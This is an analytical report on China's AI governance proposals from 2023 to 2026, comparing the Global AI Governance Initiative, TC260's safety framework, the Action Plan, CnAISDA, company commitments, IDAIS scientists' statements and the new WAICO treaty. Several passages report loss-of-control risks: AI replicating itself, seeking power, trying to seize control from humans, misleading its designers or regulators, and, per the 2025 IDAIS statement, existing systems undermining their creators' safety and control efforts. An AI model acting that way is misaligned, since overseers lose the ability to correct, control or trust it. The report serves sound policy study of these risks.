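# Frontier AI safety and loss of control in China's global AI governance proposals

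## 2023–2024: the Global AI Governance Initiative and the first safety framework

China has made three main proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) in October 2023. A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, and the World AI Cooperation Organization was established in Shanghai in July 2026. These proposals cover development, sovereignty, data and ethics, and only partly concern the most capable AI systems, how to test them, or the chance that people lose control of them. Chinese bodies have written about these dangers in more detail in domestic documents, beginning with a safety framework in September 2024.

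### Terms and legal force

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the severe risks they may bring. The usual example of such a risk is a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Britain made the term prominent with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and reports on Chinese policy, took the same focus for its 2024 survey of the field in China.

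Loss of control is harder to define. In English it usually means that an AI system acts outside effective human control. The American definition in the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) is a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee a system. The possible causes it lists include misalignment (the system pursues aims its makers did not intend), deception and self-replication. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines the term more narrowly, as a situation in which the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the outcome.

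The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (shīkòng), has a broader meaning. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the entry on it in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a Chinese companion to the Brookings list from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). He found no established definition of the word for AI in Chinese writing and proposed one: a system fails to run as people intended, or people can no longer supervise it and intervene. In one usage he collected, terrorists use a model to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and existing arms controls stop working, with no runaway machine involved. 失控 can therefore refer to a malfunctioning vehicle or to an AI that resists shutdown, and only the surrounding sentence shows which one an official means.

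The word 安全 (ānquán) is also hard to translate. English separates safety, which is protection from harm in general, from security, which implies an attacker. Chinese uses one word for both, as *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) notes, and translators choose between them inconsistently. The 2024 framework has "safety" in its official English title, but Xinhua's English report was headed *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (Xinhua, 2024). The official English version of the Initiative translates 社会安全, roughly public safety, as "social security", which English readers may take to mean pensions. The word also has a political sense, and the framework lists "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content may threaten. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) goes further, saying that Chinese and foreign ideas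 of safe AI differ in fundamental ways.

"Controllable" (可控, kěkòng) is nearly as loose. The Brookings experts take controllability to mean the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output. Ordinary banking software might meet that standard. Chinese drafters apply the word to both technologies and risks, and for risks it means little more than "manageable". A call for controllable AI is therefore only weak evidence of a fear that AI will escape its makers' control.

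The documents differ in legal force as well as vocabulary. *AI Policy in China* (2024), by Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, arranges Chinese policy in layers from binding regulation to voluntary measures. The binding rules include those on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, which the Center for AI Safety described in *AI Safety Newsletter #24*. The standards committee that matters most here is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. A company that ignores TC260's guidance breaks no law, though it may well meet the same wording later in a standard or regulation. A diplomatic proposal binds nobody unless states turn it into a treaty or domestic law.

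Three questions help show how far each of these documents covers frontier safety. Does it list severe frontier risks? What testing does it require, by whom and when? Does it cover loss of control, and in which sense?

### The Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Sihao Huang pointed out in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that this was two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China's ambassador to the UN passed it to the Secretary-General for reference in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). The *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) presented it as a blueprint for international discussions and rule-making, and it is best read as an opening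 position in a negotiation.

The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, consists of a short introduction and eleven proposals. The fifth proposal contains nearly everything in the text about the safety of powerful systems. It calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", rapid response, and management by tier and category. It also calls on "R&D entities" to make AI easier to explain and predict, to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and to build technology that others can review, monitor and trace.

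The line on human control is the Initiative's strongest safety statement. "Always" (始终) makes it demanding, and the line implies that control could be lost. But the Initiative doesn't describe how control might fail, so a factory manager with a working override switch could claim to satisfy it. The ministry's Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), does not contain the word 失控 ("loss of control").

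Other statements by Chinese officials suggest that the Initiative's line on human control was deliberate. Earlier in 2023, Zhang Jun, the ambassador to the UN, had called for stronger testing and for humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", in a speech covered by Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. At Bletchley, according to a later issue, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui cited the Initiative and asked that AI remain under human control. Premier Li Qiang called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024, according to the newsletter's review of that year. This looks like a settled position of the state, but officials did not add detail as they repeated it. When the ministry listed the Initiative's "core components" on the day of the announcement, it included risk-level testing and the word "controllable" but left out the line on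 human control.

The third proposal calls for countries to work together against the misuse and malicious use of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. The text does not mention pathogens, chemical agents or cyberattacks, although these dangers were already under discussion, and Huang's essay on the Initiative mentioned models that could help design new biochemical agents. The third proposal also calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI.

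The Initiative's fourth proposal, which complicates the third, calls for making AI technologies publicly available under open-source terms. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and supply-chain barriers that hold other countries back. Someone who downloads an open model can run it where the developer can't monitor it and may be able to remove its safeguards. A policy of openness therefore needs to address which models are too dangerous to release, and the Initiative does not do this.

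In the eleventh and last proposal, China supports discussions within the UN framework about setting up an international institution to govern AI. The institution would have no powers under the text, including over inspections, reporting or what a developer may train. Its job would be to coordinate efforts on major issues of development, security and governance. The rest of the proposal is about giving developing countries a larger voice and closing the gap in their AI capacity, which seems to have been the main reason for wanting such a body.

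The Global AI Governance Initiative says little on any of the three questions. It mentions "unpredictable risks" and terrorists, but no more specific severe frontier risk. On testing, it defines no risk levels or tests and sets no date. It has no threshold of computing power or capability to distinguish frontier models from other AI systems. It does not require developers to report results, let outsiders check them or stop if a test goes badly. Even the "should" in the English version is partly a product of translation. The Chinese text of the fifth proposal has no word for "should" or "must" and relies on the verb that introduces all eleven proposals, 倡议 ("we propose"). The Initiative implies loss of control but does not describe it.

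The Initiative's lack of test protocols is normal for a summit announcement, and officials intended lower-level bodies to supply the detail. In November 2023 Gao Lin, then head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, proposed at TC260's standards week that standard-setters treat the Initiative as a guiding framework, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

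### Framework 1.0

TC260 released the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024; Framework 1.0) in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024, during China Cybersecurity Week. The committee says in the opening paragraph that the framework's purpose is to implement the Initiative. It also described the document as technical guidance, as Qiu (2024) reported in *Governance framework promotes AI security*. The document uses "should" on nearly every page and sets out no penalties. Revised versions followed in 2025 and 2026.

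The core of Framework 1.0 is a catalogue of 26 risks. Thirteen are inherent in the technology, and TC260 sorts them by whether they come from models and algorithms, from data, or from systems. These include opaque reasoning, hallucination, poisoned training data and interrupted chip supplies. The other thirteen arise when people apply AI, and TC260 divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

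Two of the 26 are plainly frontier risks. The first, under the real-world heading, is the misuse of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. TC260 warns of AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also warns of cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. Western developers and safety institutes test for much the same risk, which they call "uplift". TC260's warning is far more specific than the Initiative's line about terrorists.

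The second is titled "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" and is one sentence long. TC260 writes that as AI develops quickly, it may acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". It was striking for an official standards body to publish this. A laboratory can test whether a model copies itself or obtains computing resources without permission, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness, and a system could be dangerous without it. The list omits deception, although a model that behaves well only when observed would make most of the tests a developer might run unreliable.

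TC260 filed this risk under ethics, alongside discrimination and changing attitudes to employment and fertility. It could arguably have gone under inherent risks, since a tendency to seek power would be a property of the model itself. Framework 1.0 uses the English phrase "loss of control" once, in a different section, to describe systems in finance, energy or transport that degrade, stop or go out of control because of improper use or outside attack. The document therefore contains both senses of 失控, but a search for the English phrase finds only the one about system failures.

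At the end of the document TC260 matches each risk with technical countermeasures. For the risks that matter here the pairings are as follows.

| Risk in Framework 1.0 | Technical countermeasures TC260 attaches to it |
|---|---|
| Misuse of dual-use technology | Limit services to their preset scope and cut features open to abuse; trace end use to prevent applications such as weapons manufacture |
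| Abuse of AI for cyberattacks | Protect the model from interference and tampering while it runs |
| Ordinary system failure, including "loss of control" in key industries | Trace end use to prevent applications such as weapons manufacture |
| AI becoming uncontrollable in the future | Equip AI systems in key sectors with efficient emergency management and control measures |

TC260's measures address weapons misuse best. Besides the two in the table, TC260 asks developers elsewhere to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets, which acts on the model before anyone can use it. The measures in the other three rows fit their risks poorly, and the last column seems to have been filled in quickly. Protecting a model from tampering does little to stop a paying customer from using it to write malware. Emergency controls in hospitals and power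 grids make sense against ordinary breakdowns, but TC260 pairs breakdowns with end-use tracing instead. The controls make much less sense against a model that copies itself out of a developer's data centre, perhaps before any hospital has bought it.

Outside the table, TC260 calls for research on explainability and on mechanisms for correcting errors, emergency plans and drills for AI incidents, and "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" from developers. These would all help with a system that pursued its own ends, but the alignment clause appears in a sentence about bias and data quality. The Initiative makes those who develop AI responsible for keeping it under human control. Framework 1.0 instead gives this duty to users in key areas such as government departments and critical infrastructure, who should ensure that AI products "remain subject to human control". Its guidelines for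 developers contain no equivalent line.

TC260 goes well beyond the Initiative on testing but leaves the main points unsettled. It says developers should run safety and security evaluations "regularly". They should set the objectives and scope beforehand, build varied test sets, combine manual and automated methods, use sandboxes (closed environments in which a model can do no outside harm), and write detailed reports with plans for improvement. This establishes who should test, but TC260 does not ask for tests of weapons knowledge or self-replication, although it describes both as dangers. It also does not tie testing to the end of training or to release, and no test result would oblige a developer to hold a model back.

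The chapter on governance comes closest to setting a frontier threshold. In it, TC260 proposes registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" have reached "a certain threshold", or which serve specific industries, and requiring them to have safety protection throughout their life cycle, from design to maintenance. This proposal ties greater obligations to greater capability, which the Initiative does not do. TC260 does not give a figure for the threshold or name an agency to keep the register.

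Concordia AI gave a similar assessment at the time in AI Safety in China, crediting TC260 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" but noting that the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at those risks. It saw more promise in the document's calls for explainability research, sharing of information about incidents, and international standards. Its criticism of the technical measures holds up better than the word "substantial", which is generous for two entries out of 26, one of them a single sentence. But Concordia AI had reason to be pleased, because a year earlier, in its *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, it had found that domestic standards mostly concerned security and robustness.

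Framework 1.0 repeats two passages of the Initiative in stronger form. It calls for a testing system "based on AI risk levels" in almost the same words, but adds the registration clause. The Initiative supported UN discussions about an institution, and Framework 1.0 supports building one. TC260 also suggests studying an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries more say. The Framework's passages on weapons and self-replicating AI have no counterpart in the Initiative. These concerns entered Chinese policy through TC260, which writes for developers, service providers and users, in a document that foreign governments had no part in negotiating. China's diplomatic text stayed as general as before. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), which contains the views on "the age of AI" that China sent to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025, opens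 with the 2023 Initiative unchanged.

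## 2025: the Action Plan, China's AI safety association and the scientists' dialogues

The organisers of the World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai each July, released China's second global proposal on 26 July 2025. The official English text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has thirteen points, compared with eleven in the Initiative. On safety, the Action Plan gives governments few tasks and no dates, and in one respect it is weaker than the Initiative.

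### The Action Plan's safety provisions

Most of the Action Plan's safety material is in point 10, which has six sentences and makes up about a tenth of the text. It first calls for "timely risk assessment" and targeted countermeasures, which should lead to "a widely recognized safety governance framework". The plan does not specify whose systems need assessing, who would assess them, or whether "timely" means before training, before release or after an accident. Thephrase "safety governance framework" is close to the title of TC260's framework. China may have hoped that other countries would start from that document, though the plan does not refer to it.

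The Action Plan then calls on countries to "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI" and to explore management by category and tier. Both ideas come from the 2023 Initiative, which called for testing "based on AI risk levels", so riskier systems would presumably have faced harder tests. The Action Plan mentions testing and tiers together but does not link them.

The plan covers information sharing and emergency response in half a sentence. In Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on the conference, the first appears as "threat information sharing", which is more specific than the ministry's "sharing of information". Such sharing could matter a good deal for frontier safety, because a developer that found its model helping to write malware could warn others before their models reached the same level. But this would require deciding what counts as an incident, who reports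 it and how quickly, and the plan leaves all of that open. It also doesn't set up a contact point for emergencies.

The Action Plan calls on countries to "explore traceability management systems for AI services" to prevent misuse and abuse. This can work when a provider runs the model on its own machines and keeps records of its customers, but it works much less well for open models. The rest of point 10 covers data protection, research spending, secure development standards, platforms for sharing good practice, and interpretability. Interpretability gets only one word in this list, but it probably has the most bearing on loss of control, since researchers who can see what a model is computing have some chance of detecting deception.

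Some provisions outside point 10 also touch on safety. Point 5 supports an "open-source compliance system" and safety guidelines for open-source communities, and limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. The Initiative had set no such limit, but the Action Plan doesn't say what makes a model sensitive. The only assessment with any sort of schedule is in point 9, which says public bodies should "regularly" check the AI they use in services such as healthcare and transport. Point 12 encourages leading countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", so that a test in one country could count in another. This proposal appears in a list of ways to help developing countries, between joint laboratories and training courses.

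The Action Plan's English text mentions neither "loss of control" nor catastrophic risk. The nearest phrases are "unprecedented risks and challenges" and the vague word "controllability", which appears twice in the introduction. The plan also drops the Initiative's demand that AI always remain under human control and its references to terrorists and military AI.

Speakers at the same conference discussed the subject openly. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang argued in his opening speech that humanity should always control AI. Zheng Nanning, a senior scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The plan most likely omits the subject because of its intended audience. Ministers and officials from more than 30 countries and international organisations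 met at WAIC, and Concordia AI judged that they had mainly discussed cooperation among developing countries.

Most of the plan suits that audience. It covers computing infrastructure and clean power, shared data, AI in industry and farming, open-source communities, energy efficiency, and training and equipment for poorer countries. In frontier safety, a threshold is a level of capability at which extra precautions begin. The word "thresholds" appears once in the Action Plan, where it means barriers to innovation that countries should lower.

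Concordia AI viewed the plan more favorably. It called the safety proposals detailed and saw strong support for joint testing and emergency protocols, as well as a growing belief that safety belongs in capacity-building and open-source work. But it doubted the plan's practical effect, because the plan was released under WAIC's name rather than directly by the central government, and nobody had named a body to carry it out. These doubts are more convincing than the description of the proposals as detailed. Support for joint testing, for example, rests on a single clause in point 12, and the plan puts no obligation on any state or company.

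### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Five months earlier, a group of Chinese institutions had published a much stronger text. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its backers present it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023 and that other countries later copied. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews to trace its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

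CnAISDA has no single founder. Tsinghua University in Beijing is at its centre, and the association's listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two bodies linked to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests AI systems and helps write standards. The most important people are Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; the AI researcher Zeng Yi; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Fu does not appear on the association's website, but she announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article.

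Several groups had wanted to be China's national AI safety institute. Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference in June 2024 welcomed the idea, and a party plenum in July set the goal of an AI safety supervision system. Would-be institutes then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some claimed on their websites to represent the country. A network let the government avoid choosing one of them, and Canada, France and India had likewise built their institutes out of existing organisations. The network also spared Chinese developers new binding rules at a time when the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, had made growth through AI an even higher priority.

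CnAISDA therefore cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Britain's institute is not a regulator either, but it began with about £50 million a year, now has more than 100 staff, and tests frontier models. Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Several of its members do test models, but the quality of their results is uneven or unclear. Singer and colleagues concluded that the association mainly represents China in conversations with foreign institutes, and also advises the government. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

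The study concludes that the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk. It is less confident that the state shares their concern, and attributes the state's support mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions. The study also expected CnAISDA to have trouble finding foreign partners, because the American government had turned away from safety as a theme and had already put the Beijing Academy on an export blacklist.

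In the English version of the text that CnAISDA circulated in Paris, the association's members call for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" to flag systems whose dangers could be catastrophic or existential. They also want the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". No Foreign Ministry proposal goes nearly this far. The Chinese version is a little softer. It also mentions catastrophic and existential risks, but it calls only for early warning (预警) about such systems and does not mention thresholds, which someone would have to set in advance.

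Singer and colleagues named that summer's WAIC as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The outcome was mixed. CnAISDA ran the conference's first main session devoted explicitly to safety, where CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, said that the association had government support. According to Concordia AI, he was the first official to confirm this in public. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the commission might be the sponsor, and Huo's appearance supports that guess. Yet the Action Plan, released the same day, contains none of CnAISDA's language on catastrophic risk. Its phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" matches the official summary of the Politburo's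 April session on AI, so the drafters seem to have taken their wording from the leadership rather than the scientists.

### Company commitments, December 2024 and July 2025

The session also produced a new version of promises made by Chinese AI companies. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium under the ministry's guidance with CAICT as its secretariat, had released the original in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues treat the promises as a domestic counterpart to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Few Chinese companies had joined the Seoul commitments. Zhipu AI signed at the summit, and 01.AI and MiniMax followed around the time of the Paris summit.

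The signatories in Seoul promised to write safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds, and to take safety measures when a model reached one. Concordia AI's description of the Chinese commitments includes no such promise. The first five commitments cover safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security, and transparency about models. The sixth, in the 2024 version, was to advance frontier safety research, with AI agents and robots as examples.

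In July 2025, CnAISDA's members kept the first five commitments unchanged and rewrote the sixth. Companies now also promise "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" and better assessment of abuse in high-risk settings. Preventing risks is a larger promise than researching them, but the revised clause drops the two examples and does not define a frontier risk. A company could therefore claim to have kept the promise by working on either fraud or pathogens. In a new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, signatories promise to join global dialogues and exchange experience in identifying, assessing and reducing risks.

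Five more companies signed in 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms firm ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models. DeepSeek had signed the year before. Concordia AI described the five as joining the original 17, which would bring the total to 22 and keep DeepSeek on the list, but this does not show that DeepSeek or any of the others accepted the revised sixth clause.

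It is almost impossible to judge whether the signatories have kept their promises. CAICT started collecting examples of good practice in March 2025, and the commitments' website had summaries of 43 of them by July. Concordia AI found the summaries generic, with no details of what individual companies do. They do not show, for instance, which models a company tested for weapons knowledge before release, or what it did about the results. CAICT planned to follow up through disclosure and testing, but the commitments are voluntary, and a company that ignores them risks only embarrassment.

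### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Individual scientists have produced the most exact language on frontier risk to come out of Chinese institutions. In October 2023 Yao, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua began the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The five meetings so far took place near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in 2026. Each ended with a joint statement by Chinese and foreign participants. Some of these scientists have influence with the Chinese state, and some work for institutions it runs, but they do not speak for it, and their signatures commit neither the government nor any company.

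The Oxford statement came out just before the Bletchley summit. Its signatories saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* from CHAI, Russell's research centre. They proposed measures including mandatory registration of advanced models, third-party audits and procedures for immediately shutting down unsafe systems (IDAIS, 2023).

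In March 2024 the group set out five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- It should not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- It should not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
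- It should not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other four.

The signatories said developers should have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability. Six months later, TC260 included self-replication, power-seeking and weapons in Framework 1.0 but left out deception.

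The head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research were among the signatories, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The scientists also presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers say the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but no official did so on the record.

In Venice in September 2024, IDAIS turned to enforcement. Under the emergency plan in its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), national safety authorities would register models, report incidents to one another, agree on tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response) and prepare a joint contingency plan. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of these measures. The signatories also called for research into ways for a state to verify developers'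 safety claims and, eventually, those of other states. Possible methods included independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

The Action Plan proposes that countries "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI", but it does not specify who must do the testing, which models it covers, when it must happen or who checks the results. The Venice signatories specify all of these. They would require developers to make a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe, "prior to deploying models whose capabilities exceed specified thresholds". Independent auditors would check it, and above an early-warning level states could require expert approval before the developer trained the model further or released it.

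The comparison is a little unfair, since scientists who sign a statement do not have to persuade dozens of governments. IDAIS left the thresholds without figures, and its signatories admitted that the science needed to control very advanced systems did not yet exist, so it might not be possible to make a convincing safety case for one.

Some of the scientists' language partly reached official circles. In Beijing, the IDAIS signatories had asked for levers to "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", and in Venice they had asked for consensus on red lines together with early-warning thresholds. The Action Plan includes none of this, but CnAISDA's Paris text includes all of it in nearly the same words, which is unsurprising because Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng were involved in both IDAIS and CnAISDA.

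The Shanghai meeting ended on 25 July 2025, the day before the plan came out, and focused mainly on loss of control. Earlier statements had treated the danger as mostly in the future, but the signatories now declared that some existing systems had shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that outsiders can verify. These red lines would specify actions that an AI must never take. Some of the Beijing red lines had concerned what a system is able to do, which is stricter and perhaps unworkable, since a capable software agent can usually copy files. According to IDAIS, two CAICT officials signed, including the chair of the industry alliance's general working group. People close to the company commitments had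 therefore endorsed a specific account of frontier risk the day before CnAISDA reissued those commitments without one.

In London in April 2026 the group turned to misuse. The signatories expected that within a year people with very limited means would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states had previously had, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In the full statement, included in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they report that frontier systems can already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that they outperform experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. If that is right, AI developers had come close to at least two of the Beijing red lines in two years, and may have crossed them. The signatories mention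 loss of control only in the closing paragraph, where they say cyberattacks should serve as a warning of it and other later dangers.

The London proposals are narrower than those from Venice and would be easier to carry out. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. For biology, the signatories want mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and official access to the riskiest models before release. They worry especially about open-weight models, which no one can recall once people have downloaded them, and suggest removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. Fu had defended open models in her article on CnAISDA's launch, conceding that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that their transparency helps people find problems. This is a good argument when someone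 can repair the flaw in the next version, but a repair does little about a copy that an attacker already has.

The signatories say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. They also want the rules on testing and delay set out in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Chinese companies had made only voluntary commitments through CnAISDA.

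## July 2026: the World AI Cooperation Organization is founded

On 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed a treaty in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), three months after the scientists in London asked for a legal compact. WAICO is the third of China's global proposals and the only one in treaty form. Chinese officials have described it mostly as a way to bring AI to developing countries. The news on frontier safety came a day later, when Xi Jinping spoke publicly about AI and loss of control.

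### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at WAIC in July 2025, on the day the Action Plan came out. Xi promoted it on 1 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. The United States skipped the leaders' part of that summit, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues noted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). By June 2026 China was speeding up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

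Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan and senior officials from Russia and Indonesia among the other signatories. Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela reportedly joined too, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of Asia Society essays by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues. No major Western democracy signed. Of the countries named, only China has companies building models near the frontier, so any rules WAICO adopts will not apply to the American laboratories.

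Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records the signings.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Its decision gives no date for entry into force. Three days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, and described WAICO as still being set up. The late signatures bring the total to only 37, so either another country signed in the autumn or the ministry counts China separately.

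Treaties that create organisations usually take effect once a set number of states have ratified them. Neither the legislature nor Guo gave such a number or said that the agreement was in force. Only China's ratification had been announced by then, so the agreement is probably not in force yet.

### What the agreement covers

The ministry's summary describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to see that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary does not otherwise mention safety.

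The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly post-Soviet telecoms authorities, counts six WAICO founders among its members and gives a fuller list of WAICO's functions. According to its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), WAICO will harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source AI. The RCC also lists "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among WAICO's objectives.

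Officials told the state broadcaster CCTV that WAICO would put capacity-building first, through training, technical cooperation, joint research and policy exchanges. It would also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. Neither 安全 (safety or security) nor 失控 (loss of control) appears in CCTV's account. Officials also said membership would not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. This doesn't rule out compulsory testing before release, since a government could argue that such tests are necessary, but officials were in effect telling prospective members that WAICO would not be a regulator.

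None of these official descriptions mentions frontier risks, model testing, incident reporting or loss of control. The agreement itself may say more. CCTV reports that it covers aims, principles, functions, organs, decision-making and membership, and a clause on testing could fall under functions and be too minor for a summary to mention. The omission of a strong clause would be more surprising, because UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and China would have had good reason to publicize such a clause there.

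Safety is most likely to enter the organization's work through technical standards, because these can specify how to test a model and what counts as failing. But members could just as easily spend years on standards for data formats, and governments' stated priorities suggest they might. Tanner and colleagues report that in written submissions before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

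### Xi's speech of 17 July

In his opening speech, his first in person at WAIC, Xi presented WAICO as "an important milestone in the history of AI development", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said more about AI's dangers than China's leaders usually do.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies examined Xi's wording in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Xi used the word 失控 ("loss of control"), and Arcesati knows of no earlier case in which he applied it to AI specifically. He had warned of loss of control in January, at a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo, but that session dealt with future technologies in general. The Initiative had called for human control but had not mentioned loss of control.

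He also distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). The first term recalls the "inherent" risks in TC260's Framework 1.0. Arcesati took the distinction as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models. Kristy Loke, one of the Asia Society contributors, translated the terms as "internal" and "external" and saw an overlap with Western concerns about control, misalignment and misuse. The second term may overlap a little less than she suggests, because 衍生 means "derived", and the risks that derive from AI could include unemployment or unrest as well as terrorists' use of chatbots.

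Xi proposed laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which are sensible measures for almost any hazard. For a frontier model, an early-warning system would need someone to decide which abilities should trigger a warning and to have enough access to the model to detect them. An emergency plan would need someone with the authority to shut the model down. The published analyses of the speech contain no such details, though a leader's keynote would rarely include them.

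Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects the details to follow within China. She predicted in the DigiChina collection that the speech would lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Her prediction concerns Chinese regulation and does not depend on WAICO.

### The companion documents and the experts' report

Two Chinese agencies released documents alongside the speech. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued an action plan for international AI cooperation in eight areas. Tanner and colleagues report that these include "security governance", computing and open ecosystems. The plan therefore addresses safety, but "security governance" could cover anything from data leaks to loss of control of a model. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, highlighted a different part of the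 plan, its promise of scientific public goods for developing countries.

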